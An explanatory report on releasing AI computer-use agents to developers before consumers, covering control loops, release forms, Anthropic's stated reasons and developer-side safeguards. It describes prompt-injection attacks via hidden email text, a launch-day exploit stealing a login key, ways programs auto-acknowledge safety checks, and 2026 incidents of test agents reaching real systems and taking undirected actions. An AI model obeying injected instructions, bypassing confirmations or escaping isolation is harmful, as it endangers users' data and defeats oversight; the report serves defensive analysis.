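# Releasing AI computer control to developers before consumers: reasons and trade-offs

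## How a model operates a computer, and the ways to release that ability

In computer use, an AI model operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. The model receives a picture of the screen and returns a click or a keystroke, so it can work in programs that nobody built for automation. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, first offered this ability to developers, the people and firms that build their own software on a model. Their programs send requests to the model and receive replies through an application programming interface (API). A developer-first release provides API access first and control of consumers' own computers later.

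Computer use is attractive because it lets a model operate software that other programs can't connect to. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* quotes Davide Locatelli, a research engineer whose agents work inside healthcare and insurance systems that have no API. His longest claims workflow fell from 32 minutes to 13 with a newer version of the tool, though this figure comes from a customer Anthropic chose to quote.

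A smaller task has the same appeal. An employee returns from a business trip with a hotel bill, a train ticket and a restaurant receipt in her email inbox. She asks an agent, a program in which a model takes a series of actions towards a goal, to file her expense claim. The agent has to find the three emails, read the amounts, fill in the form on her employer's expense website, attach the receipts and press Submit.

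### The control loop

The model runs on the AI company's servers and has no direct connection to the mouse. A second program, on the machine where the work happens, does the clicking. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build on the Gemini models, sets out the exchange between the two in four steps:

1. The program sends the model the goal ("file a claim for these three receipts") and a screenshot.
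2. The model returns a suggested action, such as a click at a certain point or a string of text to type.
3. The program carries out the action.
4. The program takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the exchange continues from step 2 until the task ends.

To click, a model has to give coordinates. Google's models give them on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, whatever the size of the screen, and the program converts them to pixels. The horizontal position is x / 1,000 × the screen's width, and the vertical position is y / 1,000 × its height. On a screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels, a click at (450, 120) lands 648 pixels from the left and 108 from the top. Claude gives its coordinates in the pixels of the screenshot. It needed special training to do this accurately, according to *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic's research post from the October 2024 launch. The same post compares the model's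 view of the screen to a flipbook. Because the model gets separate screenshots instead of video, it can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them.

The loop has become faster since then. According to Anthropic's current guide for developers, *Computer use tool*, one reply can hold a batch of actions, such as a click, some typing and a fresh screenshot. The program runs them in order and stops at the first failure. A single batch could enter the amount of the hotel bill and also press Submit, so Anthropic tells developers who want a person's approval to check before each action, not once per reply. OpenAI recommends that developers let its GPT-6 Astra model write a short script, which the program then runs. Anyone reviewing the agent's work must then judge code, which may include loops and conditions.

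In every version, the program carries out the actions that the model proposes. The program's developer can make it block an action, require a person's approval first, or end the loop. Anthropic's sample code stops after ten rounds and OpenAI's after twenty responses.

Two common safeguards, sandboxes and confirmations, build on this arrangement. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the model's actions can reach. It may be a container, which separates a set of programs and files from the rest of a computer, or a virtual machine, which imitates an entire computer. With a confirmation, the model pauses and asks the user to approve an action before it takes effect. Replies from Google's API may include a safety decision that marks the action as allowed, in need of confirmation, or blocked.

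Sandboxes and confirmations both matter because of prompt injection, in which someone places text in a web page, email or file that the model mistakes for an instruction. This can happen because the model takes in the user's request and the contents of the screen together. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives the example of an innocent-looking email with invisible text that tells Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and share them. The expense agent has to read email, and anyone who knows the employee's address can email her. A sandbox can keep the bank statements out of the model's reach, though it doesn't prevent the model from misreading the text. A confirmation gives a person a chance to notice the problem before the harm occurs.

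### Four forms of release

Anthropic tells users of its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, that when something goes wrong, the impact depends almost entirely on what Claude can read and what it is allowed to do. Both depend heavily on the form in which an AI company releases computer use.

With API access, the developer supplies the computer that the model operates. In *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison describes trying Anthropic's tool on its first day. He used a single command to start a Linux desktop in a container on his Mac, and the model worked inside it. In a setup like this, the model can reach the files in the container, the websites the developer leaves open, and the accounts the developer gives it logins for. The developer also writes most of the guardrails. OpenAI advises developers to list the permitted sites and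 actions, require confirmation of purchases and other steps that are hard to reverse, and limit steps, time or cost. Anthropic trains the model to resist prompt injection and automatically scans the screenshots, though developers can ask its support staff to turn the scans off.

The developer's program can stop the agent at any round, and the AI company can cut off the developer's access. The employee whose expenses are at stake has a stop button only if the developer built one. The developer also decides whether to use a sandbox, since the same loop would run on a laptop full of private files.

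A hosted browser runs on the AI company's servers, and the model operates it instead of the user's own machine. OpenAI's current version is part of ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out tasks. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that this browser keeps its own cookies and logins and doesn't use the user's open tabs, saved passwords or browsing history. The user signs in to a website through a separate form, so the model does not see the password, and the login stays active for later tasks until it expires. OpenAI sets the safeguards. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new website, and it should ask again before a payment or a booking. The user can take over the browser at any time. Some website owners also block automated visitors, which neither the user nor OpenAI controls.

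A browser extension lets the agent work in the user's own browser, with the accounts already open there. Claude in Chrome takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and Anthropic says it cannot filter sensitive content out of them. The company recommends using a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes that the user can choose from: the user approves the work by hand, Claude reviews its own actions and pauses over risky ones, or Claude works without pauses or checks. An employer can add a list of permitted sites. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser can also use logged-in sites, but OpenAI states that it cannot access other applications or the computer's files.

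Local control removes that last boundary. The model operates the user's own computer through a desktop app, with its files, programs and logged-in accounts. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) introduced this form for paying subscribers in March 2026 as a research preview, meaning an early release with stated limits and no promise of reliability. Anthropic's help page, *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, states that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". The app asks the user's permission before Claude enters each application, blocks some trading and cryptocurrency apps by default, and lets the user block more. The user can stop Claude at any point.

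But the user grants permission for a whole application, not for each click inside it. Anthropic warns that Claude clicks and types in the application without the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools. If Claude clicks a link in the mail program, the link may also open in Chrome, even if the user never granted access to it. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude but cannot stop the link from opening.

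The expense claim makes these differences concrete.

| Form of release | Receipts and mail | Expense website | What else the agent can touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access on the developer's machine | Copies of the three receipts, if the developer passes on nothing more | An account that the developer sets up, perhaps one that can only save drafts | Files in the container and the sites that the developer permits |
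| Hosted browser | The whole mailbox, once the employee signs in | Her own account, after a second sign-in | Other sites where a login in the remote browser is still active |
| Browser extension | The whole mailbox, already open | Her own account, already open | Other accounts in the same browser profile, within the site permissions |
| Local control | The whole mailbox, in a browser or a mail program | Her own account, or a desktop expense program | Other approved applications, the files they open and whatever is visible on the screen |

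A developer has to put each item into the container before the agent can reach it, whereas a person using a desktop app has to remember what to close or block. The table also shows why people want the forms that give the agent more access. The extension spares the employee two sign-ins, and local control works even if her employer's expense program has no website.

### Staged release before computer use

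In a staged release, an AI company makes a capability available in steps, each time to more people or with fewer restrictions. The practice began with language models that could only produce text. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes the time between steps as time to reduce risk, such as by researching possible harms and monitoring for malicious users. The standard example is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 in four sizes, from smallest to largest, over nine months while it studied the model's effects with outside partners.

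However, nobody can take back a published model. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before releasing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. But the weights leaked after 12 days.

In 2020, OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private and let approved users access the model through an API. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) treats this as an early case of a wider method, which it names structured access. Under this method, the AI company decides who may use a model and for what, and prevents users from evading those limits by altering or copying the model. It can also withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe. According to Shevlane, OpenAI acted partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared that people would use an openly published model to mass-produce disinformation.

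Solaiman places the ways to release an AI system on a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. More open releases make a system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but make its risks harder for its makers to control. Power becomes concentrated in a few large companies when releases are more closed.

Developer-first release comes from these ideas, but they do not settle whether it is right for computer use. Solaiman and Shevlane both wrote about people's access to a model. Computer use also gives the model access to people's machines, and a release that increases one kind of access can reduce the other. On Solaiman's gradient, an API is more open than a hosted service because developers can probe the model and build on it. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 followed that order, with a hosted service first and an API seven months later. For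 the expense agent, however, an API with a well-built container gives the model less access than a hosted browser with the employee's mailbox open.

Shevlane's argument needs a similar adjustment. His "local deployment" puts a copy of the model on the user's hardware, where the AI company loses much of its control. Under local control, Claude runs on Anthropic's servers and acts on the user's machine. Anthropic can still change the model or withdraw the feature, but it cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

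### What a company can stage

A developer-first release is staged by channel, with the API opening before the consumer product. This sorts people by technical skill but reveals little about their intentions. Willison, for example, needed an API key and one command, but he did not need Anthropic to approve his project.

Staging by identity means deciding access by who the user is, as OpenAI did when it vetted the developers who wanted to build on GPT-3. Shevlane gives the example of a company that does not want its language model to make medical diagnoses. The company could refuse access to anyone with that purpose instead of removing medicine from the training data. Solaiman points out that unapproved people can still get access if approved users share their passwords or screens.

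A company can also limit the number of users, whether they are developers or consumers, so that an undiscovered fault can hurt fewer people. Anthropic started its Chrome extension with 1,000 testers in August 2025 and later released it more widely, according to travis.media's *Claude for Chrome*.

Staging by permitted action means keeping the same users and widening what the model may do. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's help page, the cloud browser was not allowed to sign in to sites or make payments, and a task that needed either one stopped. The expense agent could not have opened the mailbox under those rules. OpenAI later allowed sign-ins by adding the sign-in form, Notebookcheck reported. Permissions can also differ by application within one product. According to Anthropic, when Claude operates a computer from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, it can only look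 at browsers and trading platforms and can only click in terminals and code editors, but it has full access to other applications.

Most releases combine several of these. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced a hosted browser for subscribers to one expensive plan in one country, with a model OpenAI had trained to decline banking transactions. If such a release goes well, it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the channel and how much to the small audience or the short list of permitted tasks.

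## Why Anthropic released computer use to developers first

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet model to all users, but only developers could direct it to operate a computer, through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon and Google. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), called the feature a public beta and named six companies that had already begun to explore it, including Canva and DoorDash.

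Anthropic therefore gave consumers the model but not computer use. In its two posts from launch day, it mostly explained why it released computer use at all. A few weeks later, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the remark that most clearly explains why developers got it first.

### The stated reasons

In an interview published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that the model misclicked, that nobody should leave it running on their computer for minutes at a time, and that it needed boundaries and guardrails. He called this "one of the reasons we released it first in an API form" instead of giving the model control of consumers' computers.

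Anthropic had already been open about Claude's mistakes. While staff recorded demonstrations for the launch, Claude clicked the wrong control and stopped a long screen recording, losing all the footage. In another demonstration, it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. The model completed 14.9% of the tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real desktop software, while people usually complete 70 to 75%.

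Anthropic's developer guide from the time, *Computer use (beta)*, says that Claude sometimes moved on without checking that an action had worked. An expense agent with this fault could fail to attach a hotel bill and submit the claim anyway. Anthropic told developers to make the model take and evaluate a screenshot after every step. It also suggested starting with tasks where speed mattered little, such as background research and software testing.

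The second reason was that Anthropic saw computer use as a way of lowering the barrier to using skills the model already had. Amodei explained that a programmer could, in theory, get the same results by connecting the model to other software through APIs; having the model use the screen saves people that work. He regarded the ability to help someone make weapons or to act autonomously, by contrast, as fundamentally new capabilities. Anthropic's main concerns were therefore familiar harms such as spam, misinformation and fraud, and Amodei expected petty scams to be the first misuse.

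Anthropic also preferred to discover the problems with computer use while the stakes were low. Its Responsible Scaling Policy assigns each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), which sets the safeguards the model requires. The company placed the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet at ASL-2, a level for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities. It expected later models to need ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards because they would present catastrophic risks, and it thought computer use might make those risks worse. Amodei said that control of a computer might be what allows a dangerous model to act on its abilities.

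Finally, Anthropic wanted feedback from developers. It gave them a form for reporting problems and said its researchers would use the reports to make the feature more useful and safer.

### Reasons for an early release and reasons for an API

These reasons support two different decisions. Anthropic decided to release computer use in 2024 instead of waiting, and to release it through an API instead of a consumer app.

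| Reason | Support for releasing early | Support for developers before consumers |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes mistakes and needs supervision | None; this is a reason to wait | Strong, if developers add limits and supervision |
| Computer use lowers a barrier but adds no new skill | Some, because the added danger is smaller | None |
| Problems do less harm while models are at ASL-2 | Strong | None; the same is true of consumers' problems |
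| Developers give useful feedback | Strong | Partial; developers can report faults but can't show how consumers would behave |

The model's unreliability is the only strong reason for releasing computer use through the API first, and it is the reason Amodei linked to the API. But this reason depends on developers taking precautions. Anthropic advised them to run the model in a virtual machine or container, limit it to a list of permitted websites, keep login details away from it, and have a person confirm any decision with real consequences. Many developers know how to do these things, unlike most chatbot subscribers, but the API did not force anyone to do them.

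Early users did not always supervise the model closely. Platformer's *The AI agents have arrived* quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who had early access. He asked Claude to prepare a lesson plan on *The Great Gatsby*, walked away from his computer while it worked, and saw no obvious errors in the result. But when he had Claude play a simple computer game, one mistake led to many more and he had to step in.

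Anthropic also asked developers to warn their users about the risks and get their consent. The company evidently expected some consumers to encounter computer use soon in other firms' software. The API release delayed Anthropic's own consumer product but did not keep computer use away from consumers.

The argument that computer use lowers barriers is somewhat at odds with releasing it only through an API. Amodei said that computer use would help people who can't work with APIs or who need a long time to do so. An API-only release reaches those people last, and only if a developer builds something for them.

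The timing argument applies equally to developers and consumers. Anthropic could have offered computer use to a few hundred chatbot subscribers in October 2024, and the model would still have been at ASL-2. Such a test would have shown the company how people without technical training write instructions, respond to warnings and decide which files to leave open.

Deliberate misuse might even be a reason to keep computer use away from the API at first, because a scammer who can write a program can run many copies of an agent, while a subscriber with a desktop app has one computer. Anthropic relied on other measures against misuse, building automated filters called classifiers to detect harmful use and limiting Claude's ability to create accounts or post on social media. With a US election two weeks away, it also steered Claude away from registering web domains and interacting with government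 websites.

### The objection to releasing an error-prone product

Some observers thought a company shouldn't release a product it describes as error-prone. Sherwood News' *Anthropic's new Claude AI can control your computer* reported that Anthropic was releasing the tool before it fully understood how people could misuse it. The article added that Anthropic had kept the model off the internet during training "for safety reasons", yet allowed the beta version to go online.

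In the interview, Amodei explained why the rules for internet access differ between training and release. A model's behavior is still changing during training, so he thought it unwise to let it affect the outside world then. After release, some tasks require access to the outside world, and people can put guardrails around the model. This reasoning again depends on developers to build the guardrails.

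OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba made a similar criticism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024), he accused Anthropic of releasing its agent without proper safeguards and said OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same. OpenAI was preparing a competing product, which is a reason for some caution about his judgment. But The Decoder also cites a report that worries about prompt injection had delayed OpenAI's own launch, so his concern was probably sincere.

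Anthropic replied with the timing argument. In a statement quoted in Windows Central's *Anthropic's upgraded Claude AI model outperforms OpenAI-o1 in coding*, the company said it was "far better" to give computer access to "today's more limited, relatively safer models", and that it could then develop computer use and the safeguards together. According to Digital Trends, a spokesperson also told TechCrunch that "humans remain in control by providing specific prompts". This second answer is weak because nobody had prompted Claude to stop the screen recording, and an instruction at the start of a task doesn't prevent a wrong click in the middle of it.

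The timing argument is better, but its only alternative to releasing computer use in 2024 is releasing it for the first time in a more dangerous model. Anthropic could also have continued testing with a small number of companies, so an open beta was justified only if it offered something that private testing did not.

The developer release brought in more people who were trying to break the system. *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, by the blogger thezvi, includes an early reaction from Jeffrey Ladish, whose team found a serious vulnerability on launch day that let an attacker steal a private login key. Anthropic had already warned developers that Claude sometimes followed instructions it found on web pages, and Ladish's team showed how quickly outsiders could turn that weakness into a working attack. Supporters of the release could say that this was the kind of early lesson Anthropic wanted,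 while critics could say that the company had given developers a tool with a known security weakness.

The same blogger found the idea of a model with access to a computer frightening but called Anthropic's position reasonable. He argued that advanced models were always going to be able to use computers if people let them, and that many people don't believe an AI system can do something until they see it. That disbelief is another reason to release early, though it supports a public demonstration more than an API release, since most people never see what developers do with an API.

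### The timing argument after 2024

The timing argument included a prediction that models would soon need stronger safeguards. In the interview, Amodei said he wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic reached ASL-3 in 2025. In May 2025 the company applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. By then, it had had seven months to learn about computer use while its frontier models were all ASL-2.

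Anthropic was right that the period before its models needed stronger protection would be short, and developers did get computer use before it ended. But consumers got local control only in March 2026, ten months after the ASL-3 decision. If it is better to meet safety problems before models become dangerous, the long developer stage had a drawback, because Anthropic began to learn how ordinary people use Claude on their own computers only after its strongest models needed stronger protection.

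How serious that drawback is depends on what an ASL measures. Amodei described the ASL-3 safeguards as security for the model and filters for a very narrow set of dangerous subjects. They have little to do with the ordinary risks of computer use, such as entering the wrong amount on an expense claim or emailing the wrong person. Those risks depend more on how often the model makes mistakes and what it can access. A later model at a higher safety level may even be a safer expense agent, because it clicks more accurately.

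In 2026, agents from several AI companies, including Anthropic, reached real computer systems during tests that should have remained isolated. Anthropic's prospectus for its planned stock market listing cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of how an AI system's autonomy can have unintended results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the first of the prospectus's 88 risk factors includes harmful actions "that no user or third party directed".

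These incidents support Anthropic's belief that the stakes would rise. They also involved a danger that releasing to developers first does not address, because a company trains and tests a model, and often uses it internally, before any customer has access. Protection at that stage has to come from isolated test environments, monitoring, and limits on what the company's own agents may do.

In 2024 Amodei did not expect this problem to come so early. He said a company would not have to worry about the model itself behaving badly at ASL-3, even in internal use, because the model would not yet be autonomous. He expected that worry to begin at ASL-4, when a model might be clever enough to break out of an ordinary sandbox. He thought building well-behaved models was better than trying to contain bad ones.

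The incidents don't establish whether the early release of computer use helped, because nobody knows how the agents would have behaved if Anthropic had waited another year. The agents were also taking cybersecurity tests, where commands and code matter more than control of a mouse. The incidents are therefore better evidence about internal testing than about computer use through the screen.

By 2026 Anthropic was also using controls unrelated to the choice between an API and an app. It delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It also varied access by model. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5 as a way to bring browser use and other autonomous work to everyday users. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Sonnet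 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and it kept its more dangerous Mythos and Fable models restricted. Varying access by model addresses the worry behind the timing argument more directly than the API did in 2024, because ordinary people can get help with office work without getting access to the most dangerous skills.

### Business reasons for the same order

Anthropic could have released computer use to developers first even if safety had not been a concern. Most of its revenue came from its API, so developers were the natural first customers for a new feature. In September 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had told investors to expect about $1 billion in revenue that year, with 15% from chatbot subscriptions and 2% from professional services (transcribed in Willison, 2024). That leaves about 83% for the API. Those figures were projections, but *Anthropic's API Closing on OpenAI*, investor research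 from Sacra, gives a similar share of about 80% for March 2025.

Anthropic also seemed to be aiming at business customers. It had earlier told investors that it wanted to build assistants that could do research, answer emails and handle other back-office jobs, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in beSpacific's *Anthropic’s new AI model can control your PC*. To automate this work, firms would need an API to connect Claude to their own systems.

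OpenAI offered its computer-use agent to ChatGPT subscribers before it offered an API, and Sacra estimates that 73% of its revenue came from ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI both knew about prompt injection, yet each began with its largest group of customers. This is the best evidence for the business explanation, but it covers only two companies. OpenAI also used a hosted browser, which kept the agent away from users' own files, so it could have taken prompt injection seriously and still released to consumers first.

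Limited computing capacity is another possible explanation. Computer use takes a lot of computing because the program keeps sending screenshots to the model. AI companies measure use in tokens, which are small pieces of data, and one early user quoted by thezvi went through more than 2.5 million of them in about 15 minutes. At Anthropic's price of $3 per million input tokens, that comes to at least $7.50, or $30 an hour. A subscriber who paid $20 a month would have used up the subscription's value in 40 minutes. Anthropic avoided this problem by releasing computer use through the API, where developers pay for each token.

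Later events make capacity look less decisive. Anthropic gave subscribers local control in March 2026. The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn’t* (2026) reported that growing demand led the company to make their usage limits run out faster at peak hours that same month. The capacity shortage did not prevent a consumer release then, though it may still have mattered in 2024, when the company was much smaller.

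The simplest commercial explanation is that Anthropic had no consumer product ready. Willison noted on launch day that Anthropic did not supply a computer for the model to operate. A consumer version would have needed an installer, permission screens and a stop button, while an API needed only documentation and sample code. However, this explanation is hard to separate from safety, because a company may wait for permission screens either to finish the product or to protect users.

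Competition helps to explain the timing of both releases. At the 2024 launch, Ars Technica called the development of these tools "something of an arms race" (quoted in Human Progress, *Anthropic releases AI tool that can take over the user's cursor*). OpenAI was working on a similar tool but had not released it, and an API was a quick way to be first. Anthropic's consumer launch in 2026 came weeks after Perplexity, Manus and Nvidia introduced their own desktop agents (Orland, 2026, *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks*). Improved reliability may also explain the 2026 date, since Anthropic had released a better model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that February. The company said the model still lagged behind the most skilled humans (Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic Says New AI Model Is Better at Using Computers*).

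Some of Anthropic's choices in 2024 are harder to explain by revenue. The early user who ran through his token limits also got Claude to order him lunch, but only after a lot of prompting. He found that Anthropic had trained the new model to resist logging in to accounts and making purchases, and that his agents worked better with the older model. A company interested only in sales would not make its product worse at shopping, except perhaps to avoid lawsuits. The user suspected legal fears, while thezvi thought Anthropic mostly wanted to stop people from hurting themselves. Either way, the training is evidence that Anthropic cared about harm, but it doesn't show that harm was why the company chose the API.

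Better evidence would come from a case in which safety and business interests favored different decisions. Internal records could show whether Anthropic held back a consumer version it could have sold in 2024, and whether it waited for a certain error rate or level of resistance to prompt injection before the 2026 launch. Neither of the October 2024 posts set such a condition. If Anthropic had published one, outsiders could have checked whether it released local control when the model met the standard or when competitors released their own agents.

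## What changes when a developer stands between the model and the user

In an API release, the AI company and the developer both protect the user, such as an employee who wants her expenses filed. The AI company trains the model, decides who may use it and screens some of its inputs. The developer controls the computer the model operates. The employee usually deals only with the developer's software, so she can't tell which safeguards are in place or whether the developer has turned some of them off.

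### Safeguards on the AI company's side

Every request includes a key tied to the developer's account, and the AI company can revoke that key. AI companies commonly sort accounts into usage tiers, which cap requests or spending until a developer has a payment history. Developers need separate approval to use some models. Microsoft's *Use the computer use tool for agents (Preview)*, a guide for customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, tells developers to apply for an older computer-use model even if they already have access to other restricted models. These controls can keep out a known abuser or slow down a new one, but they don't stop a careless developer who has a valid credit card or someone using a stolen key.

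Usage policies set out what developers may do with their access. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibits a list of uses and bars developers from bypassing the service's protective measures. Anthropic bans using its tool to break the law. Such rules give a company grounds to close an account once it discovers abuse, but they don't block the model's actions, and they do little about honest mistakes such as a wrong total on an expense form.

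The model's training is the first safeguard that responds to the task itself. A developer can't switch it off, but it only makes bad actions less likely. Google, like Anthropic, says it trained its model to resist prompt injection, but The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* pointed out that Google's announcement did not back this up with published research or test results.

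Classifiers, such as those Anthropic runs on screenshots, look for attacks in what the model receives. In its guide for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said the model would ask the user for confirmation after a suspected injection. In Anthropic's current version, the model checks whether the instruction really came from the user. This may mean fewer interruptions, but it leaves the decision to the same model that the attacker is trying to fool.

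Google offers a scan that blocks the action when it detects hidden instructions, but developers have to turn it on. Anthropic's scan is on by default, and the company lets developers opt out because the scan may not suit tasks that run without a person involved. Those tasks also have nobody watching for attacks that the model misses.

### How a safety check pauses an action

Some warnings go to the developer's program instead of the model. Microsoft's guide to the older OpenAI model describes three checks. The service looks for hostile instructions in the screenshot, websites unrelated to the task, and websites it classifies as sensitive. Both website checks need the page's address, so if the program doesn't send it, only the screenshot check works.

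Suppose the hotel's email contains hidden text that tells the expense agent to open another website. The check works as follows:

1. The program sends a screenshot of the email.
2. The reply contains the model's next click and a pending safety check, which has an ID, a code for malicious instructions and a written warning.
3. The program holds the click and shows the warning to the employee.
4. If she approves, the program clicks, takes a new screenshot and sends it back with the ID of the check.
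5. If the ID is missing, the API rejects the request and the run stops.

A developer reported this rejection on OpenAI's forum in *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*. The API had returned an error, and the developer asked how to make the model ignore the problem and continue.

Unfortunately, developers can easily automate the acknowledgement of these checks. The program can copy the ID from each reply into the next request, and the API will accept it. Microsoft tells developers to hand every flagged action to the end user, but the API has no way to verify that a person has seen the warning. OpenAI's *Input Items*, part of the API's reference documentation, describes these checks as ones "acknowledged by the developer". With automatic acknowledgement, the run continues as if the check did not exist, and the records make it look as if someone approved the action.

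Another weakness is that the API can't stop a program from taking a flagged action. It sends the warning with the proposed click, but can enforce it only by rejecting the program's next request. Microsoft's Python sample, which uses prepared screenshots, handles each action without looking for a pending check. On a live website, the same loop could press Submit on a flagged page and only then stop with an error.

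Google uses a similar exchange. Its API can mark an action as needing confirmation, and the program must then include an acknowledgement when it reports the result. The API enforces this requirement even when the user has approved the action. In a bug report, the GitHub user anant-acog described clicking "Yes" in Google's own agent software, after which the API rejected the next request because the acknowledgement was missing.

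Google's guide tells developers to ask the user, and a comment in its sample code mentions the option to terminate, but the sample function prints the warning and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. If a developer copies the function unchanged, the application will acknowledge warnings automatically. One of OpenAI's current samples is safer because it stops at any pending check. It tells developers to add a human approval step only when their application can handle one.

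Google also lets developers switch off safety policies for particular kinds of action, including payments, messages and changes to files. This makes sense for an agent that only archives old files. But in June 2026, Google added a note that the API may still require confirmation and that programs must handle it, according to *Gemini Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to Google's documentation.

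### Safeguards on the developer's side

The developer's most important safeguard is the sandbox, because it limits the damage from a harmful action, whatever the cause. In a sample container from OpenAI, the model operates a Linux desktop that can't reach outside websites, other containers or the developer's network. OpenAI tells developers to keep personal files and login details out of the container. The container's files disappear when it stops.

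A sandbox fails when the developer puts too much inside it, such as a shared folder of private documents or a browser with a logged-in bank account. Anthropic makes this point about its Cowork product, whose isolated environment protects the user's computer from code that Claude runs but doesn't limit what Claude can do with access the user has granted.

Developers can use a hosted sandbox instead of building their own. OpenAI lists several firms that host browsers or desktops for agents, and it advises developers to use the host's network rules to restrict what a session can reach. Hosting involves another company, which has its own policy on the data it handles.

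Most useful tasks need some internet access, so the developer also needs a list of permitted sites. Google considers a list of banned sites a good start but a list of permitted sites more secure. The developer should enforce the list in the browser or network settings, because a model misled by a prompt injection may ignore a list in its instructions.

Enforcing a list of approved domains doesn't prevent every leak. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, a summary of a May 2026 post by Anthropic, mentions incidents in which data left through approved domains. For example, if the user and an attacker both use an approved file-sharing site, the agent could upload a file to the attacker's account.

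Confirmations cover actions that the agent has permission to take but shouldn't take alone. OpenAI divides these actions into three groups:

- The user must take over for the final step of a password change or to get past a browser's security warning.
- The program must ask immediately before the agent deletes data, makes a payment, installs new software or submits something on the user's behalf.
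- The user can approve some actions in the original request, such as uploading files or logging in to a site she asked the agent to visit.

OpenAI advises developers to let the agent do the safe work first and to ask the user for confirmation just before the risky step. Typing sensitive data into a form already counts as sending it, so the program should ask before the agent types it unless the user has specifically approved that use. Confirmations fail when the program doesn't recognize a risky step or when the user approves without reading.

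Logs help people find out what went wrong, though they don't prevent it. Google recommends recording the prompts, the screenshots, the model's proposed actions, the safety responses and the actions the program took. With Claude, Anthropic processes the screenshots and requests but doesn't store the session's files or its record of clicks and keystrokes, which stay with the developer. If the developer keeps no log, the employee may never learn why her claim was wrong. A log full of screenshots can also expose her hotel bills and travel dates, so the developer has to protect it.

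### One expense claim in a container

The expense agent from the first section shows how these safeguards work together. Suppose the developer runs it in a new container for each claim and gives it a dedicated account on the expense website that can edit drafts but can't submit them. Network rules allow it to connect only to that website.

The employee selects the three emails herself, and the developer's program copies the receipts into the container. The program signs in to the dedicated account before it takes the first screenshot, so the model never receives the password. Anthropic lets developers put login details in the model's instructions, but it warns that working in logged-in applications increases the risk from prompt injection.

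The model opens the hotel bill, reads the amount and types it into the form. It does the same for the train ticket and the restaurant receipt, attaches the three files and presses Save Draft. The program then checks the saved draft on the website, since OpenAI advises developers not to rely on the model's report of success. The employee opens the draft in her own browser, compares the amounts with her receipts and presses Submit. The program then deletes the container.

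The agent needed permission to read three files, visit one website, edit a draft and upload attachments. Because it had no other permissions, several harms could not happen.

| Harm | Can it happen here? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads or forwards other emails | No | The mailbox is not in the container |
| The agent deletes files on the employee's laptop | No | The container has no connection to the laptop |
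| The agent sends the receipts to an attacker's website | No | The network rules block every other site |
| The agent submits a false claim | No | Its account can only edit drafts |
| The agent enters the wrong amount | Yes | It has to type the amounts |
| Hidden text in a receipt leads the agent to change the draft | Yes | It has to read the receipts |
| The agent copies private details into a comment that colleagues can read | Yes | It has to write on the expense website |

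The first four harms are impossible only while the container, the network rules and the account limits work as intended. An attacker could still exploit a flaw in the container software or a mistake in the developer's settings. But hidden text in an email would not be enough, because even a model that obeyed it couldn't forward the employee's bank statements from this container. Better training alone would only make the model less likely to try.

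This protection makes the agent less useful. The employee now has to search the mailbox and submit the claim herself, both of which the agent did in the original task. The developer could save her some of this work with an ordinary script that collects receipts from known senders, without letting the model see the rest of the mailbox. If the developer gives the model access to the whole mailbox, the first harm in the table becomes possible again.

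### Required and recommended safeguards

The container run depends almost entirely on choices that AI companies recommend but don't require. The table compares their current guides for developers.

| Safeguard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and key | Required | Required | Required |
| Scan for hostile instructions | On by default; support staff can turn it off | The API may return safety checks, which the program must handle | Off by default; the developer can turn it on |
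| Confirmation of risky actions | Recommended | Recommended, with a detailed list of actions | The API marks some actions, but the developer can switch off categories |
| Sandbox | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| List of permitted sites | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

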